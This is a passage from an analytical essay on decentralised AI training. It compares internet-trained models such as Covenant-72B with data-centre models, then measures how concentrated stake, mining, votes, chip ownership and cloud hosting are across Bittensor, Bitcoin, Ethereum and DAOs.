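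In tests on two existing models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on accuracy. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the running model's responses by 3%. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched slices by training them further would have needed at least 60% of the text required to train a model from scratch.

All of this assumes that the attacker has only a small share of the machines and cannot occupy every slice at once. Pluralis occupied every slice in its own run, so the method would protect a model from contributors but not from an operator in that position.

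### How good were the models?

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against two earlier models trained over the internet and against models trained in ordinary data centres. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage).

| Model | Parameters | Text tokens | Training | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
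|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

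Covenant-72B is clearly better than the earlier internet-trained models. Psyche's 24.2% on MMLU is about what guessing would produce, since each question has four possible answers. Covenant-72B's results against the data-centre models are mixed. It led them on MMLU only after Covenant AI changed the training text near the end of the run. Before that, it scored 62.5%, below both. The lead therefore reflects the choice of text more than training over the internet.

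The data-centre models were also old by March 2026. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the academic project LLM360 released K2 in 2024. Lidin and colleagues chose them because they were similar in size to Covenant-72B, and K2 was also trained on a similar amount of text. The comparison is a sensible test of whether training over the internet makes a model worse, and the effect appears to be small. But it doesn't show whether Covenant-72B is worth choosing over newer models in 2026. Covenant AI based the architecture on Llama 3, which Meta had released in April 2024 after training it on about 15 trillion tokens, but left Llama 3 out of the comparison.

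Avraham and colleagues made a better controlled comparison by training a second copy of their model in a data centre for the first 27,000 steps, with the same text and compression. The internet version's error was slightly higher. It also processed only 63% as much text per unit of rated computing power as a conventional cluster training a model of similar size.

### The distance to the largest models

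Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so Covenant-72B took 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Covenant-72B used about a fortieth as much computing as GPT-4 and a thousandth as much as Grok 4. To match Grok 4 in the same time, it would have needed around 17,000 peers with eight B200s each, instead of 17. The Pluralis run was smaller still, at about 3 × 10²² operations.

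Optimists point out that volunteers have pooled far more hardware than this. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, a protein simulation project that had 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first pool to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would take less than six days, and training Grok 4 would take about 16 years. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are too low, because training a model is a different kind of work. Protein simulations can run separately for a long time, while machines training one model have to keep exchanging results.

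Larger models might make the exchanges easier. In a July 2026 scaling analysis, Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between slices but quadruples the calculation inside them, so each machine needs half as much bandwidth for the same amount of computing. But bigger slices require newcomers to download more data before they can start, and the number of copies that can stay in agreement does not rise with model size. The analysis is mostly arithmetic, and nobody has yet tested it with a much larger open run of this type.

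Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to reduce the need for exchanges by giving each block of the model its own learning goal, so that a worker can train one block without waiting for the others. On a small text model, the results were close to those of ordinary training. In their simulations of slow connections, the results were almost as good as with full participation when 86% of updates arrived before a deadline, but much worse when fewer than about 60% did. Someone still has to set that deadline, and so decides how slow a connection can be before a worker's updates are left out. In their test with six workers, a coordinator averaged the updates, and all the workers were GPUs inside one machine.

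Better methods may not narrow the gap, because the largest companies can use them too. Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to stay ahead, since they can afford far more chips and the expensive high-speed memory that goes with them.

One reply is that a model can be useful without being the best. A school that wants help with translation or a clinic that wants to summarise its notes may be satisfied with a much smaller model. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap models under collective ownership could help keep people and countries from becoming powerless. I agree that such models can be useful, but anyone making this argument must also explain why the school shouldn't just download a free model from a large company.

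The strongest reason for people to learn how to train a model together is that companies may stop giving models away. Those who already knew how would then have an alternative.

### What contributors have not yet had to settle

These runs show that strangers' machines can train a working language model over the internet, and that training can continue when many of them leave. They are much weaker evidence about shared control, because the organisers and contributors never openly disagreed. Covenant-72B took roughly three months at its normal pace, and the Pluralis run took 40 days. In both, contributors joined a project whose goals, text and rules were already in place, and the organisers decided when it was finished. Pluralis, for example, ended its run after 60,000 steps, although it had set the learning-rate schedule for 154,900.

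A real test would need a dispute over something that mattered to both sides, such as the choice of training text, the division of income or who may use the finished model. The dispute would also have to last long enough for the losing side to organise, leave or start a rival network. Contributors to Covenant-72B could have taken the published weights with them, but they would still have needed a new validator, new storage and a way to pay one another. Covenant AI has since broken with Bittensor, the network on which it trained the model.

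## Measurements: how concentrated stake, mining and votes are

Anyone can look up what each Bittensor wallet holds and earns, as on most blockchains. A wallet is an account, and one person can open many. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the stake belongs to a few wallets without the network's cooperation. They have made similar counts for Bitcoin's miners, for people who stake ether, and for organisations that vote with tokens. Most of these researchers use the same three measures, which can produce very different results for the same network.

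### Three measures and an example

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income and wealth. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one party among many holds everything. To calculate it, sort the n holdings from smallest to largest, so that the holding x has rank i. *How Decentralized is the Governance of Blockchain-based Finance* (2021) gives the formula:

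G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n × Σxᵢ)

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index when they judge mergers. It is the sum of each party's squared share, s:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized parties that would produce the same index, so an index of 0.1 corresponds to ten equal parties.

The Nakamoto coefficient takes its name from Bitcoin's unknown inventor. With shares sorted from largest to smallest, it is the smallest number k for which:

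s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > ½

Some researchers use a different threshold, such as one third.

Suppose eight parties hold 30, 25, 15, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5% of a network's stake. The numerator of the Gini formula is 310, and dividing it by 8 × 100 gives 0.39. The Herfindahl index is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + (4 × 0.0025), or 0.195, about the same as for five equal parties. The Nakamoto coefficient is 2, because the two largest parties together hold 55%.

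If 92 people now open wallets and leave them empty, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.95, although nobody has gained or lost any power. If the eight parties instead spread their stake over 100 wallets with 1% in each, all three measures indicate near-perfect equality, even though the same two parties still hold a majority.

| | Gini | Herfindahl | Nakamoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight parties with one wallet each | 0.39 | 0.195 | 2 |
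| The same, plus 92 empty wallets | 0.95 | 0.195 | 2 |
| The eight parties' stake spread evenly over 100 wallets | 0 | 0.01 | 51 |

Some researchers report the Nakamoto coefficient as a percentage of all wallets, so empty wallets again distort the result. In the example, counting them would lower the percentage from 25% (two of eight) to 2% (two of 100).

The Herfindahl index can also be misleading about who is in control. If one party has 51% and 49 others have 1% each, the index is 0.265. With three equal parties, the index is higher, at 0.333, even though none of them can win a vote alone. The Nakamoto coefficient correctly shows that control is more concentrated in the first network, but it doesn't show whether the parties it counts would work together.

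### Bittensor before February 2025

Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun collected 6.66 million daily records from the Bittensor network for *Bittensor Protocol*. The records run from March 2023 to February 2025 and cover 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets, which are separate markets for particular AI tasks. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they may have an interest in finding faults. But their data came from public records, so Bittensor's supporters can repeat the count.

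In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority. Rewards were less concentrated. The top 1% received about 24% of them in the median subnet.

The median Gini coefficient for stake was 0.99, which suggests that almost everything belonged to one holder. But the median Herfindahl index was only 0.089, about what 11 equal holders would produce. Under the older American merger guidelines that Lui and Sun cite, anything below 0.15 counts as unconcentrated. (The authorities have since lowered that limit to 0.10.)

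The gap between the two measures seems to come from the empty wallets. The overall figures count miners, who don't need much stake, together with validators, whose influence depends on it. Many of the wallets had probably also left, since a subnet can hold at most 256 participants at a time (Maymin, 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*), and Lui and Sun counted 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in some subnets over the whole period.

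The daily snapshots are more informative because they should leave out wallets that had already left. In these snapshots, 1% to 2% of the wallets were typically enough for a majority, or roughly three to five wallets in a subnet with all 256 places filled. So the Gini coefficient exaggerates the inequality, but a handful of wallets could still have controlled a typical subnet.

Larger subnets tended to be less concentrated, with a correlation of −0.67 between the number of wallets and the Herfindahl index. The correlation between age and the index was −0.59, and the index levelled off at about 0.08 after six months. Lui and Sun conclude that growth and maturity spread out the stake. This is plausible, but older subnets have also had more time to accumulate wallets, so these correlations don't separate the effects of size and age. In some of the largest subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could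 still have formed a majority.

### What the network paid for

Lui and Sun also found that rewards on Bittensor were much more strongly correlated with stake than with performance. Among validators, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.95 for stake and about 0.50 for performance. Among miners, it was 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and 0.10 to 0.30 for performance.

Some of this is by design, since a validator's pay depends on its stake, much as a Bitcoin miner's depends on computing power. The result for this network's miners is more surprising, because the payment formula that Lui and Sun give doesn't include a miner's own stake. Perhaps successful miners leave their earnings staked, in which case high rewards would cause high stakes instead of the other way round.

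The performance scores mostly reflect the opinions of the validators with the most stake, so they are not an independent test of quality. If the largest validators all prefer a poor answer, a miner who gives it will still score well.

To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun propose that the network ignore any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile, the level that 88% of wallets fall below. When they applied this cap to past records, the proportion of wallets needed for a majority rose to about 20%, or some 50 wallets in a full subnet. Softer rules, such as counting the square root of each stake, only doubled or tripled the proportion.

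Lui and Sun don't discuss what would happen if large holders split their stake among several wallets, each below the cap. The limit of 256 places would make this harder, but a holder who occupied enough of them would regain the lost influence and push out other participants. Kwon and colleagues' theorem describes the same difficulty for rewards.

### Bittensor after the redesign

The records end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among its subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide them. Now each subnet has its own token, and people support a subnet by buying its token with TAO, the network's main currency.

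Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, explains that each subnet has a pool containing TAO and its own token, and that the token's price is the amount of TAO divided by the amount of the subnet token. A purchase must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 100 of each, so the price is 1. A buyer who adds 10 TAO takes out about 9.1 subnet tokens, which leaves 110 TAO and 90.9 subnet tokens and raises the price to 1.21. In a pool with 1,000 of each, the same purchase would raise the price by only 2%.

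From February to November 2025, subnets received new tokens in proportion to their prices, so a rich buyer could redirect income to a small subnet quite cheaply. Since then, each subnet's share has depended on how much TAO people put in minus how much they take out, with recent weeks counting most. Maymin points out that both rules create a feedback loop, in which subnets that attract more money receive more new tokens. The redesign took the decision away from a committee of 64 validators, but it gave the most influence to people with money to invest, who may include the same validators.

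There is much less evidence about stake since the redesign. An unsigned blog, TAO Outsider, estimates that the ten largest validators hold about 34% of total stake. If that is right, no ten validators have a majority across the network. But this doesn't show that Bittensor has become less concentrated since Lui and Sun's study, because they measured each subnet separately. Someone with a small share of the whole network's stake can still dominate one subnet.

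The trading site Taoswap now displays a Nakamoto coefficient for each subnet, according to Tao Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor*. This should make subnets easier to compare. Even a high coefficient would not mean that every kind of control is widely spread, because one foundation runs the computers that add blocks to Bittensor's record and a small group holds the upgrade keys, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*.

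### Bitcoin's mining pools

Bitcoin mining pools usually label the blocks they mine with a short text tag. b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) describes how researchers use these tags to work out each pool's share of mining.

Over about a week in mid-May 2026, Foundry mined 31.6% of Bitcoin blocks, AntPool 15.3% and F2Pool 11.4%, according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. For a similar week in early October, Hashrate Index put their shares at 26.6%, 21.0% and 16.4%. It took three pools to reach a majority both times (a Nakamoto coefficient of 3), although in October the two largest were together only 2.4 percentage points short of one.

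D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a tracker from a mining company, also gives a coefficient of 3 for the last week, month, quarter and year. It puts the Herfindahl index for the last month at 1,491 on a scale where 10,000 is a monopoly (0.149 on the scale from 0 to 1), and labels this "unconcentrated". That figure is just below the old American limit, and the figure for the last year is just above it. Both would count as moderately concentrated under the current limits.

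Bitcoin mining used to be more spread out. In May 2017, the two largest pools together had less than 30% and the top six had less than 65%, according to the Világgazdaság opinion article *Így bukik meg a Bitcoin legfontosabb ígérete a számok tükrében* (2026). By December 2025, the top six were mining about 90% of blocks. In April 2025, b10c had put the share of six pools at more than 95%.

These counts may still overstate how independent some pools are. A pool's operator chooses the payments for the next block and sends this plan, called a template, to the pool's miners. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* describes an analysis from early 2025 in which templates from two smaller pools, Poolin and BTC.com, were 99% and 98% similar to AntPool's. Templates from several other pools, including SpiderPool, were more than 80% similar.

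Similar templates don't prove that one operator instructs the others. But if SpiderPool was still using AntPool's templates in May 2026, its 10.7% of blocks would have brought AntPool's share to 26.0%. AntPool and Foundry together would then have had a majority, and the Nakamoto coefficient would have been 2.

A pool's share of mining also overstates its power if its miners are willing to leave. The investment company ARK Invest and the data company Glassnode also calculated a coefficient of 3 for Bitcoin, but they stress that pools don't necessarily own the mining machines. Glassnode's *The Decentralization Spectrum* (2026) estimates that a miner with 1% of the network could switch off in about 30 seconds. The miner could then join another pool. But Protos reports that many miners rarely or never move away from templates led by AntPool's parent company.

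Contributors to an AI training run have fewer alternatives to switch to than Bitcoin miners do. A Bitcoin machine can do the same job for any pool, but each training run has its own model, software and entry rules.

### Ethereum's validators and staking services

Ethereum, the blockchain behind most of the token-voting organisations that researchers study, replaced mining with staking in September 2022. Its validators lock up ether, propose blocks and check one another's. In *Analyzing Reward Dynamics and Decentralization in Ethereum 2.0*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) measured validators' rewards during the first two months after the switch. The Gini coefficient for these rewards was below 0.2, far lower than the coefficient for wealth in any country.

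But the figure is low mostly because validators were counted individually. At the time, each validator represented a stake of 32 ether, so someone with 32,000 ether could run 1,000 of them. This is the same problem as in the 100-wallet example, on a larger scale. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not group validators by owner or staking service, and recommend doing so in future research.

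Counts that do group them give very different results. ARK and Glassnode found that three entities hold enough ether to cross the critical threshold. TheWeal, a less authoritative source, puts the number at four in *Solana validator count crosses 2,000* (2026) and attributes about 28% of the stake to Lido, a service that pools deposits and stakes them for its customers.

ARK and Glassnode give both Bitcoin and Ethereum a coefficient of 3, but this does not mean the two are equally concentrated, because the thresholds differ. According to Asianet Newsable's *ARK, Glassnode Rank Bitcoin Most Decentralized*, the study used 51% of computing power for Bitcoin and 33% of stake for Ethereum. A third of the stake is enough to obstruct agreement among Ethereum's validators, whereas rewriting Bitcoin's record requires a majority of its computing power. The study ranks Bitcoin as more decentralised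 overall, partly because its coins are more widely spread.

The choice of unit also matters for Solana, another staking blockchain. ARK and Glassnode put its coefficient at 19 and TheWeal puts it at 32, both using a threshold of about a third. Part of the difference may be because TheWeal counts validators, while ARK and Glassnode count the entities behind them.

A holder's share of all coins can also be much smaller than its share of the votes. Only about 32% of ether was staked in May 2026, according to Tao Daily, so a third of the stake is less than 11% of all ether. One company, Bitmine, owns 4.9% of all ether and has staked most of it, according to *Bitmine's ETH Treasury Hits 4.9% of Supply Amid Staking Risks* (Jones, 2026). If it staked everything, it would have about 15% of the stake. It could not withdraw that stake as quickly as a Bitcoin miner can switch off. Glassnode estimates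 that unstaking 1% of the network can take weeks when many others want to leave.

### Votes in token-governed organisations

Stake and computing power determine who maintains a blockchain's record. Many projects decide on rules and spending by holding votes in which each token counts as one vote. Token holders usually have to name a delegate before their tokens count, and they can name themselves.

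*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) studied three such organisations: the lending service Compound, the exchange Uniswap and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives wallets readable names. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to 21. In 17 of them, fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the votes, and in 12, three or fewer did.

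| | Delegates forming a majority, March 2022 | Delegates forming a majority, January 2023 | Holders forming a majority, January 2023 | Gini among delegates, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 18 | 19 | 94 | 0.938 |
| Uniswap | 11 | 11 | 30 | 0.999 |
| Compound | 8 | 6 | 25 | 0.996 |
| Strike | Not studied | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |

Strike, a small lending service, has the lowest Gini coefficient in the table even though a single delegate controlled it. It had only four delegates, so there were few tiny ones to raise the coefficient. ENS had nearly 12,000 delegates, many of them people who had named a delegate only because claiming free tokens required it.

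The table also shows that votes become more concentrated when holders delegate them. This doesn't necessarily make an organisation less democratic, because a popular delegate may represent many small holders. In ENS, delegates with such broad support held about half the votes. In Uniswap and Compound they held about 10% or less, and most of the rest belonged to delegates who got more than half of their votes from one wallet. In many of these cases, the delegate may also own that wallet.

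Low turnout reduced the number of tokens needed to win. Fritsch and colleagues found that less than 15% of the tokens in circulation were used in an average Compound or Uniswap vote, so 7.5% would have been enough to win. They cite a turnout of about 70% among shareholders of American companies. Uniswap's second-largest delegate had almost 12.8 million votes and had never used them. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) found that in many of the ten organisations it covers, richer holders were more likely to vote, which makes the votes cast even more concentrated than the tokens.

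Fritsch and colleagues found that the largest delegates, who together held at least 90% of the votes, disagreed with the other delegates on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals and 1 of 10 Uniswap proposals. The large delegates may have listened to the small ones, or the small ones may have followed them. Controversial ideas may also never have reached a final vote, since a Uniswap proposal first has to pass two informal polls. *New Online Communities* (2023) cites an approval rate of around 90% across a much larger set of organisations, as one would expect if the main arguments happened before the final vote.

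The people who run a project can also outvote everyone else. In *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) found that contributors, those most closely involved in a project, held a voting majority on average in at least 7.54% of organisations and had decided at least one proposal on their own in 20.41%. Tokens tended to change hands shortly before the vote on 1,202 of 8,116 proposals. A count of token holdings on an ordinary day can therefore miss a majority that someone assembles just before an important decision.

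One way to make voting power less concentrated is to give each person one vote. Proof of Humanity does this, and it was the least concentrated of the ten organisations studied in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*. But identity checks can put people off. The lending project Goldfinch requires token holders to prove their identity before they can vote, and only 0.43% of its tokens had voting rights in September 2025 (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*).

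Networks that supply computing or storage seem to follow this pattern too. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024) reports higher Gini coefficients in organisations that run infrastructure or make investments than in others. But counting votes in a GPU network such as Akash or a storage network such as Filecoin would not show who supplies the machines. Measured by computing power, the Pluralis training run probably had a Nakamoto coefficient of 1, since the company seems to have supplied more than half of that power.

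### Votes that belong to someone else

Many people leave their tokens with an exchange, the way investors leave shares with a broker. The exchange's wallet may then look like one large holder, although thousands of customers have a claim on the tokens in it. Feichtinger and colleagues left these wallets out of their count because the tokens in them usually can't be used to vote.

When exchanges and financial programs don't vote with the tokens they hold, everyone else's votes count for more. Pahari and colleagues studied 48 organisations and found that exchanges held, on average, more than 10% of the tokens, excluding those in treasuries or not yet released to their owners. In 14 of the 36 organisations where holders had to register to vote, exchanges and financial programs held more tokens than all registered voters combined.

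Exchanges may not always abstain from voting with customers' tokens. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, then withdrew after a public outcry and said it had made a mistake. Lido doesn't require registration. Pahari and colleagues report that Binance holds more of Lido's voting tokens than anyone else, enough to guarantee the result of a vote. An exchange could therefore use its customers' tokens to set policy for a service that accounts for more than a quarter of all staked ether, if it were willing to face the public reaction.

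Other owners choose to give up their votes. The trading service Curve gives the most votes and income to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many instead use an intermediary, which locks the tokens for them, keeps the votes and gives them a tradable token that pays most of the income. Three intermediaries each hold a majority of the votes at a service. Convex has 53% at Curve, StakeDAO has 57% at Angle and Aura has 65% at Balancer.

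The locks stop an outsider from buying tokens, voting to empty the treasury and selling the tokens immediately afterwards. Pahari and colleagues found that none of the organisations that required locking had suffered an attack of this kind. However, the locks also ended up giving control to the intermediaries.

Pahari and colleagues suggest letting one wallet divide its votes among many delegates. An exchange could then pass each customer the votes for their own tokens, as some stockbrokers already do for shareholders. The trading project 0x is the only one of the 48 projects that lets a wallet split its votes, and the only one where delegation did not concentrate votes further. An exchange's customers might not vote, however, since many bought the tokens as an investment.

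## Market data: chips, hosting and legal power beneath the network

Votes and stake determine who can win a decision inside a network. But every member also depends on the companies that sell and house the machines, and on the governments that regulate those companies. Some of these companies and governments are control points already in use, because they have stopped or excluded members of dispersed networks. Others are only potential control points, because they don't seem to have used their power against such a network.

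### Who owns the chips

Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five largest American owners together have 71%, and Chinese companies have just over 5%. Everyone else has about 24%, equivalent to nearly 5 million H100s.

This remainder is almost as large as Google's share, so smaller owners seem to have plenty to pool. Matching Grok 4 in the time that Covenant-72B took would require about 136,000 B200s. Even if each B200 counted as three H100s, that would be less than a tenth of what the smaller owners have.

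Most of these owners are probably companies, though, and many have already promised their chips to customers. Epoch AI thinks the most important group is the neoclouds, newer cloud companies that focus on AI. The largest, CoreWeave, rents chips to OpenAI and Meta. Projects that governments outside the US support to further their national interests accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of those projects too. A pooled network would have to outbid existing customers or wait for their contracts to end.

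These estimates cover the leading AI chips from five manufacturers and appear to leave out gaming cards, which most contributors to the Pluralis run used. Ownership of all GPUs is therefore less concentrated than 71% suggests, although gaming cards are less useful for very large models.

By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, a little under a third of the world's total. OpenAI used the most, about 1.7 million. It rents nearly all of its chips, but having several suppliers and a commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 gives it bargaining power that someone renting eight GPUs to join a training run lacks.

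### How a supplier's decision reaches an owner

A few companies control each stage of making an AI chip. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) covers nine large cloud providers. Most of the AI chips in these clouds were Nvidia's, and factories in Taiwan made the vast majority, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

A large buyer can reduce this dependence by designing its own chips. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, while the other four large American owners rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Google still needs a factory that can make advanced chips, as well as high-bandwidth memory, which only Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix make. *On Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter from a company in the compute business, puts memory at more than 60% of the production cost of a B200. If that is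 right, a 20% rise in memory prices adds at least 12% to the cost of making a B200, the chip Covenant-72B's participants relied on.

When chips are scarce, the seller also decides who gets them first. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. ICLE, an American think tank, argues that AI laboratories and the largest cloud companies have tied up the best capacity in multi-year deals, so smaller European buyers have to accept whatever price the market sets. ICLE is arguing against European rules that would exclude foreign cloud companies, so it has a reason to stress how hard independence would be. But its argument applies even more strongly to an individual who wants eight B200s. A supplier that serves its biggest customers first will leave small ones waiting, even if it has no hostility towards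 them.

Export rules control access to chips by forbidding their sale. After the US tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, official exports to China paused. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, at least on paper. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export a more advanced chip, the H200. Export control is clearly in use as a control point, but it doesn't block all access. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers and other unofficial sellers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

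Allocation, price and export rules all affect purchases of new machines, so a pool of existing machines could keep running for some years after a supplier refused to sell more. The pool would have trouble growing, and it would shrink as the hardware wore out or became too slow to meet the network's requirements.

Manufacturers can use drivers and licence terms to restrict how owners use their hardware after the sale. A driver is the software that lets a computer use its GPU, and Nvidia writes the drivers for its own cards. In 2021 it released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a driver that detected Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. Nvidia did this to keep cards available for gamers, and it applied the limit only to new models. Still, people who bought one of these cards couldn't make full use of their own hardware on a network of their choice.

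Nvidia had also changed the licence for its gaming-card drivers in 2017 to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The clause would not have affected a contributor with a gaming card at home, but someone who installed a rack of the same cards in a commercial building might have breached it, unless training a model for blockchain tokens counts as blockchain processing. Nvidia does not seem to have used either power against pooled AI training, but the mining limit shows that it can use a driver to discourage a particular activity.

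### Which countries have the clouds

People who can't buy a suitable machine may be able to rent one if a cloud company offers it. Hawkins and colleagues counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were in only 33 countries, and nine of those countries had chips suited to running models but not to training them. Brazil was the only country in South America with a region that had AI chips, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

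How much independence a country has depends on which of Hawkins and colleagues' three levels one looks at:

- Where the data centres are. The European Union had 27 AI-capable regions, the US 26 and China 22, so Europe looks as well supplied as either.
- Who owns them. American companies run many of the European regions, and only the US, China and a handful of European countries had regions that belonged to their own companies.
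- Who supplied the chips. Even a European cloud in a European data centre will probably depend on Nvidia.

The ownership result partly reflects the sample, because all nine companies were American, Chinese or European. Together they had about 70% of the world market, but the sample omits smaller local providers elsewhere and public supercomputers. The count also treats a region with a few chips the same as one with tens of thousands. It is better evidence of where a customer can rent AI chips than of how much compute each country has.

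Other estimates also point to American dominance. The World Bank attributes 87% of global cloud computing exports to the US. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). These companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, which keep data in the customer's own country. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, such products can increase domestic control but probably do little to reduce dependence on the vendors.

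A government that wants to influence AI developers can go through the companies that rent them chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes compute providers as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, mainly for customers whose use passes a high threshold. Pooling compute from several providers might weaken this oversight. If 17 contributors each rent eight GPUs from a different provider, each provider sees only a small customer, not the whole training run. Regulators would have to get their information from whoever coordinates the run, or ask the providers to combine what they know.

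Control over a system brings legal liability under several kinds of regulation, so cloud companies don't always want control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* finds that they have claimed or given it up as it suited them.

### Many validators in a few places

A network can have thousands of participants who rent machines from the same few companies. In 2021 Amazon hosted 37% of the active stake on Solana, according to the headline of a news report cited in *GPoS* (Motepalli, Garg and colleagues, 2025). That was more than the third needed to stop Solana's validators from reaching agreement, even though Amazon owned none of the tokens. An outage at an Amazon data centre disrupted the network the same year.

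The outage was an accident, and a dependency like this becomes a control point only when the host can deliberately deny service. Hetzner, a German hosting company, did so in 2022 when it banned Solana validators from its machines. Hosting has therefore already been used as a control point for blockchains, but for AI training it still seems to be only a potential one. For instance, Cloudflare could have interrupted Covenant-72B by closing the storage accounts, but nobody has reported that it tried.

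A banned participant may be able to move if another host has suitable machines. Moving a validator is fairly easy because it needs only an ordinary server and a copy of the blockchain's records. Moving eight B200 GPUs out of a rented rack is harder, particularly if data centres with enough power and cooling are full.

Motepalli and colleagues used data from autumn 2024 to study where validators are located in five networks that choose validators by stake. About 1,400 Solana validators had known locations, but these came down to 118 places when the researchers merged validators within 20 kilometres of one another. They then added up the stake in each country. The table combines their country shares and Gini coefficients with a count of how many countries it takes to pass one third of the stake.

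| Network | Three largest countries | Their combined stake | Countries needed to pass one third | Gini by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | US, Netherlands, Finland | 58.0% | 2 | 0.88 |
| Solana | US, Germany, Netherlands | 54.2% | 2 | 0.77 |
| Avalanche | US, Germany, Ireland | 52.2% | 2 | 0.71 |
| Sui | US, Germany, UK | 42.7% | 3 | 0.57 |
| Aptos | Germany, US, Singapore | 33.8% | 3 | 0.51 |

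No single country could stop any of these networks, but two or three acting together could. The Gini coefficients are harder to compare, because Ethereum probably has many more countries with a tiny amount of stake, and each such country raises the coefficient as an empty wallet does. Ethereum's validators were in more than 1,000 separate places, and Aptos's were in only 46.

The locations are also uncertain. Motepalli and colleagues estimated many of them from internet addresses, which validators can disguise. For Avalanche, they had to leave out nearly a third of the stake because its location was missing. They also counted Ethereum a second time, including computers that keep a copy of the record but don't validate. The Netherlands' share was 3.6% in that count, compared with 18.7% in the first. The US came first in both counts, with 27% and 31%, so its lead is more reliable than the order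 of the countries behind it.

A machine's location may matter to a court even if its owner lives abroad. Motepalli and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has claimed authority over Ethereum transactions because of where its validators are located. The claim would be weaker if the machines were more spread out, but American owners would still have to obey American law wherever they put them.

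Motepalli and colleagues propose giving more voting power to validators that are far from the others. Each validator would get a score:

score = λ × share of stake + (1 − λ) × distance score

The distance score runs from 0 to 1, and a validator's votes are its score divided by the sum of all scores. With λ at 0.5, this rule reduced the paper's measure of geographical inequality by an average of 45% across the networks. The paper recommends keeping λ at 0.5 or above so that stake remains the main source of power.

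As the formula stands, this safeguard doesn't work against someone with several identities. Suppose 100 validators each have 1% of the stake and a distance score of 1. With λ at 0.5, each has a score of 0.505 and 1% of the votes. If one of them splits its stake among ten identities, and the distances stay about the same, their scores add up to 5.005. The owner then has 9.1% of the votes with 1% of the stake. A minimum stake for each validator would limit this. Somebody would also have to verify where the machines are, and would become another gatekeeper.

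### Sanctions and Ethereum's relays

The dispute over Tornado Cash shows how a government can influence a network without contacting most of its members. Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that mixes people's coins so outsiders can't easily trace a payment. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, which made it risky for American companies to handle its transactions.

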